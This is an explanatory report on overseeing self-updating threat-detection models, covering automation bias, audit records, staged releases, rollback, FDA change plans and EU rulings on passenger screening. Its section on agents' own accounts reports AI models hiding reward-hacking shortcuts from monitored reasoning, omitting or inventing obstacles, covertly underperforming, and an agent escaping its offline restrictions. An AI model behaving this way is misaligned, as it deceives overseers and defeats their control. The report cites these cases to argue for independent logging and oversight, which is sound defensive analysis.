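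The cadets' military training may explain why they did better than the public, but the study can't show this because they also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. More importantly for threat analysis, neither aircraft experiment tested what happens when a system gives no warning. Participants were always shown an aircraft and asked for a decision, whereas an analyst who receives no alert may not know there is anything to decide.

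Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because correcting it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a medical trial cited by *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help to automation bias. The AI may have prevented other errors, so the figure doesn't show that the clinicians did worse with it than without it.

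### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that governments use human reviewers to justify systems they shouldn't be using. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials could use their own judgement, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The documents rarely cited evidence that officials could do what was expected of them.

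Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to recognise its bad predictions. Green considers this harder than making the predictions. If the staff can't do it, the requirement for a reviewer still makes the system seem safe, so an agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. And when the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little say in choosing it.

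Green describes the case of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the officers' investigation. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. Better work by the officers could have prevented this arrest, but the software would still have been unsuitable for the job.

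Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, show evidence that the algorithm improves staff decisions, and obtain public approval before using it. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

One reply is that human review fails when reviewers work under bad conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm rarer or less severe. A reviewer who approves everything in a few seconds doesn't meet that definition, so the failure of such reviewers doesn't show that good ones would fail.

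Some evidence supports this reply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three other studies with such experts found only weak signs of it. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

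But the errors in Bono's trial occurred under good conditions. The participants were professionals doing their usual kind of work, had a financial reason to find malicious emails, and could inspect the messages, links and attachments themselves. The information was sufficient, since most analysts who had the same evidence but no verdict recognised the malicious email, but nearly half of those who saw the false verdict missed it.

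Letting reviewers reject an AI's advice can also make decisions worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

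The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. They often rejected the AI's advice, partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. Most would have earned more by always following it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Green describes a similar problem in US courts, where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White ones with the same risk score.

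The reply is therefore only partly convincing. Reviewers need time, evidence and the power to refuse, but can have all three and still miss errors or add their own. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* concludes that oversight needs testing because it works in some applications and fails in others. Green would agree that it needs testing. His criticism also concerns people who review single decisions. It applies much less to people who examine a model before anyone uses it, which is close to what he recommends.

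### How could a team make review more effective?

**Planted test cases.** A security team can mix old attacks, falsely marked "harmless", into an analyst's normal work and count how many the analyst catches. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which researchers record whether overseers notice and correct a system's errors while monitoring it for a set time. Bono's trial shows that this method can reveal a weakness that does not show up in average accuracy.

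A team needs a fair number of planted cases to estimate an analyst's miss rate precisely. If an analyst misses nine of 20, the exact 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from 23% to 68%. With 46 misses out of 100, it narrows to between 36% and 56%. The planted cases also have to look like ordinary ones, or analysts will be careful only when they suspect a test. Even a good set covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. Bono's trial shows that planted cases can measure how well people review, but it didn't test whether planting them makes people more careful.

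**Random audits of unflagged cases.** Worledge and colleagues' audit found errors that were otherwise unlikely to be reported, since only about 6% of defendants in such cases respond to the court. Attacks in unflagged cases are also unlikely to be reported, because nobody has noticed them.

Suppose a company's software closes 1,000 emails a week as harmless, and 5% of them are malicious. A random sample of 60 would contain three malicious emails on average and take about an hour to check. At the miss rates in Bono's trial, an auditor would find about 2.5 of the three without seeing the software's verdicts, but only 1.6 after seeing them, so the company should hide the verdicts from the auditor. An hour a week would be enough to show that the software was missing many attacks, but it would not be enough if threats were as rare as they are at the border.

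Green cites experiments in which people who gave a preliminary answer before seeing an algorithm's advice made better use of it. Answering first doesn't remove automation bias, though. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, and some still switched to a wrong answer. This approach also takes about as long as working without the algorithm, so a busy team might use it only for serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

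*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends independent judgement, and written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing. Asking for both makes sense given the experiment with 2,784 people. If analysts have to explain only their refusals, agreeing is less work, so the procedure encourages them to approve mistakes. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may discourage good overrides as well as careless ones.

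A company could require a person's approval for only a few changes, such as a new data source, a different definition of an attack or a higher cutoff for alarms, and let routine updates go live after they pass a fixed test. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests considering five things when deciding how much a machine may do alone: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can check it, and whether an adversary might exploit it.

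Such approvals can take fairly little time. Sangfor's team spends about two hours at the start of each update to its filter, or about 30 hours for the 15 threats it faced between April and June 2026. With fewer decisions, reviewers have more time to examine each one. But the experiments on automation bias tested people on single emails, aircraft and applicants, so we can't tell from them whether someone who approves three changes a month examines them carefully or gets used to saying yes.

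### Could another AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer could look at every alert and every new model, which no human team of ordinary size can do. It could also help people review faster. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks debt cases and supports each recommendation with quotations from the court file, which let users check its claims quickly. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who did not.

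Other forms of help are riskier. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions an AI was unsure about. One kind of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but brought no significant improvement when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgements, evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. Assistance without the judgements caused no statistically clear harm. A cautious design would therefore show reviewers the evidence but withhold the AI's verdict, at least until they have decided.

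If an AI replaces the human reviewer altogether, it may have the same blind spots as the AI that built the model. Ghanem expresses this with a formula. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on case $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that a mistake gets past both is

$$P_{\text{escape}}=\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

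The first term is the average of $b$ multiplied by the average of $t$. The covariance is positive when the builder and the reviewer have trouble with the same cases. Suppose each fails 55% of the time on the hardest tenth of cases and 5% of the time on the rest. Each then has an average failure rate of 10%, so a company that assumed their failures were unrelated would expect an undetected mistake in 1% of cases. The real figure is

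$$0.1\times 0.55^2+0.9\times 0.05^2=3.25\%.$$

Using a different supplier's AI as the reviewer may not solve this, because suppliers often train on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites research that found language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. The broader claim that AI systems building, defending and testing software will fail together is still a hypothesis. Human experts with the same training can also share blind spots.

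A company can check for the problem by planting mistakes from an unrelated source and comparing the reviewer's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the builder's own mistakes. If it misses 10% of the planted mistakes and 30% of the builder's, the reviewer and the builder probably share a weakness. Another kind of check, such as the program that Bao and colleagues used to catch inputs recorded too late, may then help more than a second language model.

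## What records and procedures let errors be found and undone?

Some mistakes will get past every reviewer, human or AI. People usually discover them later, when a flagged person complains or an attack succeeds. By then a self-updating system may have replaced its model many times.

### Following one wrong flag backwards

Suppose a border agency retrains its model every week. On 14 May the model gives a nurse a score of 0.91, above the cutoff of 0.80, and officers question her for three hours. She complains in September, and an auditor tries to find out why the model flagged her.

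September's model scores the nurse at only 0.30, so an auditor who had only that score might conclude there was never a problem. Version 212, which was in use on 14 May, again scores her at 0.91, mainly because her phone number also appears in a convicted smuggler's file. The auditor then checks the data provenance, the record of where each input came from, when it was known and how it was altered. The smuggler's entry dates from 2019, but the phone company didn't give the nurse the number until 2022.

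This explains the flag, but not why the model relied so heavily on shared phone numbers. In the training data, 40 people with such a link are labeled "threat", and 31 of those labels came from one officer who had listed everybody in a suspect's contacts. The system had also built a candidate model that ignored phone links. That model caught nine of the ten known threats instead of all ten, but raised a third fewer false alarms. The system rejected it because the test rewarded only recall. A duty manager approved version 212 together with 11 other updates in one afternoon.

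The agency now has several things to fix besides the nurse's file, and the auditor could find each of them only because somebody had kept the right record. This is a reasonable minimum:

| Record | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The model version and cutoff in use that day | Reproduce the score |
| The inputs as they stood, with their provenance | Tell a wrong fact from a bad rule, or spot a fact that arrived late |
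| The training data and labels | Find out where the model learned the pattern, and who else it may affect |
| The rejected candidates and their scores | Judge whether a better model was available, or how much luck helped the winner |
| The test results and the test itself | Tell whether anyone could have seen the fault before release |
| Who approved the version, when, and what they saw | Find out whether anybody really examined it |

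The provenance record also makes automatic checks possible, such as the one in *LeakBench* for inputs recorded too late.

An agency should also record why it uses each input. Canada's border agency screens air passengers by comparing their travel data with indicators of possible threats. In its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, found that the border agency had complied with the Customs Act but had not documented its screening well enough for anyone to verify that it followed other rules on passenger data. NSIRA considered this a greater weakness in the manual method, in which officers go through flight lists, than in the automated one. Software can log every step it takes, which officers seldom do.

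Infonews.ca reported that in several instances the border agency lacked an adequate justification for an indicator, which created a risk of discrimination. The agency agreed to NSIRA's recommendation and said it would record the information or intelligence that justifies each indicator.

### EMBERS's audit trail

*‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the audit trail of EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in Latin America. The system archived all the data that passed through it and recorded each processing step in a database. An analyst could pick any warning, see which model and later processing had produced it, and open the tweets or articles behind it with the relevant passages highlighted.

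The record of later processing was important because EMBERS's final program could rewrite a warning. If a model predicted a protest in an improbable city, the program could substitute a more likely city nearby. It also used past protests to fill in missing details. A warning could therefore name a city that none of its sources mentioned, and an analyst with only the sources could not have known where that city came from.

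The archive held about 3 billion messages in 12.4 terabytes. If storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it all costs less than $300 a month, so expense is a weak reason not to keep an archive. Privacy is a better reason to limit what is kept, since a complete archive of travellers' data would be a tempting target for thieves.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not mention any record of model versions, rejected models or the people who approved changes. The trail also starts from a warning, so it is little help in investigating a protest that EMBERS missed. When the faulty date-finding program made EMBERS miss the growth of Brazil's protests in March 2015, there was no trail to follow for the missing alerts. To investigate misses, a system also has to log the cases it scored below the cutoff and the alerts it suppressed. With the archive, a team can then run old messages through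 both the old and new programs and compare the results.

### Describing a model and rebuilding it

A reader can understand a model from its description but be unable to check it. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. They explain that its second version combines two kinds of neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity along with the scan. The full architecture, training procedure and data preparation are proprietary, however, so an outsider could build a similar model but not the same one.

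To rerun a model and reproduce the nurse's 0.91, an auditor needs only the saved model file and the code that prepares its inputs. Rebuilding the model by training it again also requires the exact training data in their original order, the training code and settings, the version of every software library, and the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices.

Rebuilding is more work, but it lets the auditor change one thing at a time. Suppose the auditor corrects the officer's 31 labels and retrains version 212. If the nurse's score falls to 0.35, the labels were a main cause of the flag. If it only falls to 0.88, the auditor has to keep looking for other causes.

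An exact match isn't always possible. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

$$(0.1+0.2)+0.3=0.6000000000000001,\qquad 0.1+(0.2+0.3)=0.6.$$

Chips that divide up the work differently add numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow over a long training run. The auditor can account for this by rebuilding the model several times with different seeds. If the nurse scores between 0.88 and 0.93 each time, the rebuilt models are close enough to explain the flag. If her scores range from 0.55 to 0.93, officers stopped her partly by chance, and the agency should know that.

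Model-building agents are harder to rerun. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and its supplier may change or withdraw it. An auditor who runs the same agent on the same task a year later will probably get different code. An agency therefore has to record the search as it happens, including every candidate model's code, the data it used and its score.

### Why an agent's own account isn't enough

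Agents already keep notes on what they try, but these notes can leave out what an auditor needs. Letting the agent write this record would therefore be convenient but risky.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published when it released the model, gives one example. In a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

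Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful.

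OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself, according to OpenAI researchers quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

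In threat analysis, a missing file that an agent doesn't report could do a lot of damage. Suppose an agent can't open the payment records for March, trains a new model on the other months, and reports only that the model is ready. The model may pass its test and still fail to detect a fraud that began in March. A log of file operations would include the failed attempt even if the agent didn't mention it.

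The record should come from software outside the agent's control. The sandbox can log every command, every file the agent opens and every candidate model it trains, while a separate program computes the scores. The agent should be able to add to this log but not edit it.

The agent's notes are still worth keeping. In *BAITBENCH*, agents often questioned their own methods in their notes and then submitted the result anyway. An auditor should take such doubts seriously, but shouldn't treat their absence as evidence that the work was sound.

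### Changing a live model in stages

A complete record helps after a mistake. An agency can also release new versions in a way that limits how many people a mistake affects.

The team can start by running the new model beside the old one on live cases, while only the old one's flags take effect. At the border agency that screens 100 million travellers a year, the old model flags about 274 people a day. If the new model would flag 550, the team finds out on the first day, before officers have stopped anyone because of it. But the team can't tell whether the extra flags are right unless somebody checks them, and officers normally investigate only the old model's flags.

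Next, the agency can use the new model for a small, randomly chosen share of travellers. Suppose it has a fault that doubles the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only once officers start acting on its flags and feeding back their results. If the model screens 1% of travellers for two weeks, it will flag about 77 people instead of the expected 38. That difference is too large to be chance, so the agency can detect the fault after it has affected about 38 extra people. A full release would have affected more than 3,800 over the same two weeks.

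Such a trial reveals almost nothing about missed threats. If there are 100 threats a year among all travellers, the trial has about a 4% chance of including at least one. A company that faces hundreds of login attacks a week would learn much more from the same procedure.

The agency could also limit how far a model may change without a person's approval. An obvious limit is the share of all travellers whom the old and new versions treat differently, but it doesn't work when flags are rare. In a group of a million travellers, the old model flags about 1,000. A new model could flag 1,000 completely different people and still agree with the old one on 99.8% of travellers. It is better to measure the share of flags that the new version keeps:

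$$\text{share kept}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of people the approved model flags, $B$ is the set the new model flags, and $A\cap B$ is the set both flag. In the example, the share kept is zero, so the update would have to wait for a person to review it.

As with detection rates, small changes add up, so each new version's flags should be compared with those of the last version a person approved. If each weekly update replaces 2% of the previous version's flags at random, only about 35% of the original flags remain after a year.

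Some faults will appear only after full release, so the agency also needs a way to stop the model quickly. An alarm that requires a person to act may be too slow. In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In two and a half hours, a border model would screen roughly 28,500 travellers. An automatic stop would take the model out of use as soon as, say, the number of flags left an agreed range or an important data source went missing.

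The model has to be replaced, usually by the last approved version, and this return to an earlier version is called rollback. It works only if the agency has kept everything the old model needs, including its cutoff and the code that prepares its inputs. If a supplier has since changed the format of its data, the old model may fail or, worse, run on wrong inputs without an error message. Teams should rehearse a rollback before they need one.

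Attackers can also exploit an automatic rollback. If they know that a flood of suspicious logins makes the system return to last month's model, they can cause the flood and then use an attack that last month's model missed. A rollback should therefore alert the security team, who can keep the newer model's alarms running until they understand what happened.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

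Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is slow for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

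A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, the second explains how the maker will develop, test and release it, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. An earlier version of the guidance, FDA (2024), recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The plan should state whether software or people will make each change, and how often. For automatic updates, the agency suggests clear limits on what the software may change.

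The tests have conditions that would have prevented several of the failures in self-updating systems. The maker has to keep the test data separate from the training and tuning data, and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

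The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that was 20% faster and equally accurate could go into use without a new application. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new application, because the plan didn't include that change.

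Fibresolve's second version is an update made under such a plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for its maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse, a margin the maker had set beforehand.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diseased patients found (recall) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
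| Share of other patients correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the test was mainly meant to rule out serious harm, which it did. The first version is still used for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

The margin is generous, though. A model that finds 41% of cases could in principle lose nearly a quarter of those detections and still pass, given enough test patients. The maker also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version. Using them once more does little harm, but testing weekly updates on them would gradually make the results less reliable.

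A company could write a similar plan for its login detector:

| Change | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| Weekly retraining on new labels, with the same inputs | Automatic release if the new version passes fixed tests against the original and latest versions |
| A new input, such as typing speed | Two weeks beside the old model, then a person's approval |
| A cutoff outside the agreed range | A person's approval, with an estimate of the extra missed attacks |
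| Using the scores to judge employees' honesty | Not in the plan, so the company needs a new approval |

The last row follows the FDA's rule that a changed device must keep its intended use. Threat-analysis agencies would benefit from the same rule, because it is easy to turn a model for finding forged passports into one for finding people likely to overstay a visa. The advice to tell users about each update would also apply, because an analyst who doesn't know the model has changed may misread its alerts.

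The tests are harder to carry over to threat analysis. Surgeons had taken tissue samples from 94.7% of the patients in the Fibresolve study, so the labels were highly reliable, whereas a border agency doesn't know how many threats it missed. Attackers, unlike lung disease, can also change their behaviour to avoid detection. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and tests, which could help attackers. Such a plan could work well for frequent attacks. For very rare threats, an agency could set limits on false alarms and on how much the flags change, but it couldn't honestly promise to maintain recall.

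Even in medicine, few makers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024.

### What rollback can't undo

Going back to an older model does not remove the nurse's flag from the border agency's records. Officers may have passed the flag to the police, an airline or another country, and each of them may have made a decision because of it. In 2017, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada audited the country's passenger screening and examined, among other documents, records of travellers' information passed to police and intelligence agencies.

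A US case shows how hard it can be to correct such an error. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list by filling in a form the wrong way round. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. Officials told her they had removed her name, but the next day airport staff told her she was on the list. She used the government's redress procedure, but couldn't learn from the reply whether she had ever been on the list.

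Ibrahim sued in 2006, but the agent discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), a federal judge ordered the government to search its watchlists and related databases and to remove or correct every reference to the mistake. Most people could not keep up a lawsuit for eight years. The mistake did not involve a predictive model, but a model's wrong flag would spread through the same databases.

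Canada has its own no-fly list, which the public safety minister oversees. Officials review the list every 90 days, and people on it can challenge their listing or ask for removal. NSIRA's *Review of the Passenger Protect Program and Secure Air Travel Act* covers these steps, among other things. The Canadian campaign group FIPA said in *Government must take immediate action to address serious concerns* that the review had uncovered serious flaws and violations of the law. So even regular reviews and a formal complaints process don't guarantee that a list is run properly.

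Complaints are a weak safeguard because they depend on people knowing that they were flagged. A traveller who is searched may suspect it, but someone whose visa application takes a year longer than usual probably won't.

An agency with good records can look for wrongly flagged people without waiting for complaints. Once the auditor has found the 31 bad labels, the agency can rebuild the model without them and rescore everyone the faulty versions flagged. If it flags about 100,000 people a year, a computer can do this in minutes. Those who now fall below the cutoff were probably flagged because of the bad labels. The agency can then correct their files and, if it recorded where each flag went, send the correction to every recipient and ask each to confirm the change.

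It also has to remove those flags from its training data, or the next model may flag the nurse again.

Correcting the files doesn't make up for a missed flight or a lost job. Somebody has to consider the person's circumstances, and the agency may owe compensation. It may also have to reopen decisions that other agencies made partly because of the flag, such as a visa refusal.

### Auditing secret systems

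Security agencies have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. If smugglers know which inputs a model uses, they can change their behaviour. An audit record may also name informants or contain other travellers' private data. But secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart.

A common compromise is to let inspectors who are cleared to read classified material examine the system and publish what they safely can. NSIRA does this in Canada. It can review national security and intelligence work across the government, including the police, the armed forces and the border agency, and judge whether it is lawful, reasonable and necessary. Its passenger-screening report shows that such a body can publicly criticise a secret programme without listing the indicators the programme uses.

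NSIRA can only make findings and recommendations, so it depends on the agency or on public pressure for results. It also can't verify what nobody wrote down, and its main complaint about the border agency was a lack of records.

Models that change often are harder to inspect. The passenger-screening review covered November 2020 to September 2021. A model retrained daily would have gone through more than 300 versions in that time, and inspectors who saw only the latest one would learn little about the rest. Inspectors therefore need the archive of past versions. They should also choose at random which flags to trace, because an agency that chose the examples could select only those that reflect well on it.

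Inspectors also need to know that nobody has tidied up the archive before their visit. An agency can make this detectable by computing a short fingerprint of its records each day:

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},\,r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the day's records, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous day's fingerprint, and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The agency sends each day's fingerprint to the inspectors, who can't work out the records from it. If somebody later alters the entry for 14 May, the fingerprints for that day and every later day will no longer match the inspectors' copies.

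The fingerprints can't show whether an entry was true when the agency made it. An inspector still has to check a sample of entries against outside evidence, such as the phone company's record of when it gave the nurse her number.

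## What does the law allow?

A border agency that lets its model change itself could break the law, even if it archives every version and opens the archive to inspectors. European courts have ruled on this directly, while US federal rules mostly leave it to the agencies.

### The ruling on air passengers

The closest ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains*. The Belgian human rights group of that name had challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the directive behind that law was valid and how to interpret it.

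The directive makes airlines send their booking records to a passenger information unit in each member state. These records can include a passenger's seat, luggage weight, payment details and meal requests, as Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (2023). The unit may compare the records with lists of wanted people and objects, and may also check them against "pre-determined criteria" meant to find suspects the police don't yet know about. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of such criteria: a passenger flies on a route common in drug trafficking, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash.

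In paragraph 194 of its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". The assessment process includes the criteria and the weight given to each one.

Suppose a unit gives 3 points for a suspicious route, 2 for a late booking and 2 for paying cash, and flags anyone with at least 6. A passenger who books late and pays cash on an ordinary route scores 4. The software then learns from recent cases and raises the weight of cash to 4. The same passenger now scores 6 and is flagged, although nobody at the unit has decided that a late booking and cash are enough for suspicion. The ruling forbids this kind of change.

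The judges gave their reasons in paragraph 195. The directive requires a person to review each match and officials to monitor whether the screening is lawful. The judges thought self-learning technology could make both checks pointless, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. The passenger might then also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, since it is hard to argue that a flag was discriminatory without knowing what caused it.

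Under the ruling, the unit must review the criteria regularly, update them when circumstances change, and use its experience with false alarms to reduce them. A person has to take part in each change to the criteria.

### What the human reviewer has to do

Before a passenger information unit sends a match to the police, a member of its staff must examine the case individually, without relying on automation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this involves:

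- The unit may pass on a match only if the review finds grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and no reason to think the result is discriminatory.
- National law must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for the review, so that staff treat similar cases alike.
- The unit must document the automated processing and the human review.
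- The police can't take a decision that seriously affects someone on the basis of the automated result alone. Where the reviewer and the program disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority.

The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities may keep the exact criteria secret at that stage. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

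These duties would have helped the nurse in the earlier example, whom a border model flagged because a smuggler's file contained her phone number. A reviewer would have had to consider whether a shared number was enough for reasonable suspicion. But the duty to review covers only matches, so it wouldn't reveal smugglers the program missed because of an update.

Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula note in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the judges left member states to set the rules for reviewers with little guidance. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that staff who face thousands of false matches can examine each one properly.

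### Is machine learning banned?

Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 194 prohibits. Kuşkonmaz calls the ruling a "de facto ban" on machine learning in passenger screening, to the extent that the technology does not guarantee an effective remedy. Two days after the judgment, Thönnes's *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022) had already argued for a narrower reading. He thinks the judges prohibited only systems that change their criteria without human involvement, or that are too opaque for a court to check. Most AI of the time might fall under the prohibition, but a later system could give satisfactory reasons for its flags, and people already take part in some kinds of machine learning. Security agencies could therefore get around the prohibition with "the right AI systems". Thönnes had worked for a group litigating against the directive, and wanted the judges to strike down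 all of it.

Kuşkonmaz shares the worry that agencies will look for loopholes, but thinks suitable systems will be hard to find. A program's rules aren't pre-determined if it learns for itself how to combine its inputs, even if the list of inputs is fixed. On Kuşkonmaz's interpretation, the authorities must also be able to explain how the system reached its decision about a particular person, so that the person can challenge it. A mathematical description of the model might not be enough.

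Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous and takes a middle position, that an agency may use machine learning to set criteria, but only under very strict conditions. Gerards also questions the judges' trust in people, because officers who write criteria from their own experience can stereotype too and may cause just as many false alarms. In Gerards's view, documentation and access for courts and supervisors would protect passengers better than a human reviewer.

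The wording of paragraph 194 favours the narrower interpretation. If the judges had meant to exclude all machine learning, they would not have needed the words "without human intervention or review". The directive also lets units analyse passenger data to create new criteria, as *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* (Irion, 2022) points out, and does not require them to do so by hand. But the reasons in paragraph 195 also apply to some models that never change, because a frozen model with thousands of inputs may be as hard to explain as one that retrains every night. An agency that relies on the narrower interpretation should therefore choose a model whose individual flags it can explain in court.

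The judges did not discuss generation, testing, deployment and later changes separately. Applied to those four steps, the two interpretations would have roughly these effects:

| Step | If the ruling is close to a ban | If people may approve machine-built models |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | People write the criteria and set the weights | Software may propose them, if people can understand and explain the result |
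| Testing | People check the criteria for false alarms and discrimination | Software may run the tests, but people examine the results |
| Deploying | People put the criteria into use | The model goes live after a person approves it, and then stays fixed |
| Changing | People revise the criteria regularly | Software may prepare a new version, which waits for a person's review |

Under both interpretations, a system that deploys its own new versions unchecked is illegal for this purpose, and a person still has to review every match. The more permissive interpretation leaves open what counts as reviewing a new version. The duty manager who approved the nurse's model along with 11 other updates in one afternoon did take part in the change, and the judges set no minimum for how closely such a person must look. However, an approval that nobody could explain afterwards would be hard to defend in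 court.

### What member states have done

Belgium's own case ended in October 2023. According to the Belgian Constitutional Court's press release *The Court partially annuls the Law* (2023), the Belgian unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, and it must review each match within 24 hours. The ruling requires Belgian law to be interpreted as including the prohibition, but the Belgian judges repeated the EU court's wording and so didn't settle what it means.

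Other countries have been slower. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some member states had begun to adapt, but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, made recommendations on six subjects, including intra-EU flights, independent approval of police requests and how long units may keep data, but none on self-learning systems. In July 2026 the board republished the statement with one footnote changed, so its official guidance still doesn't address the dispute over paragraph 194.

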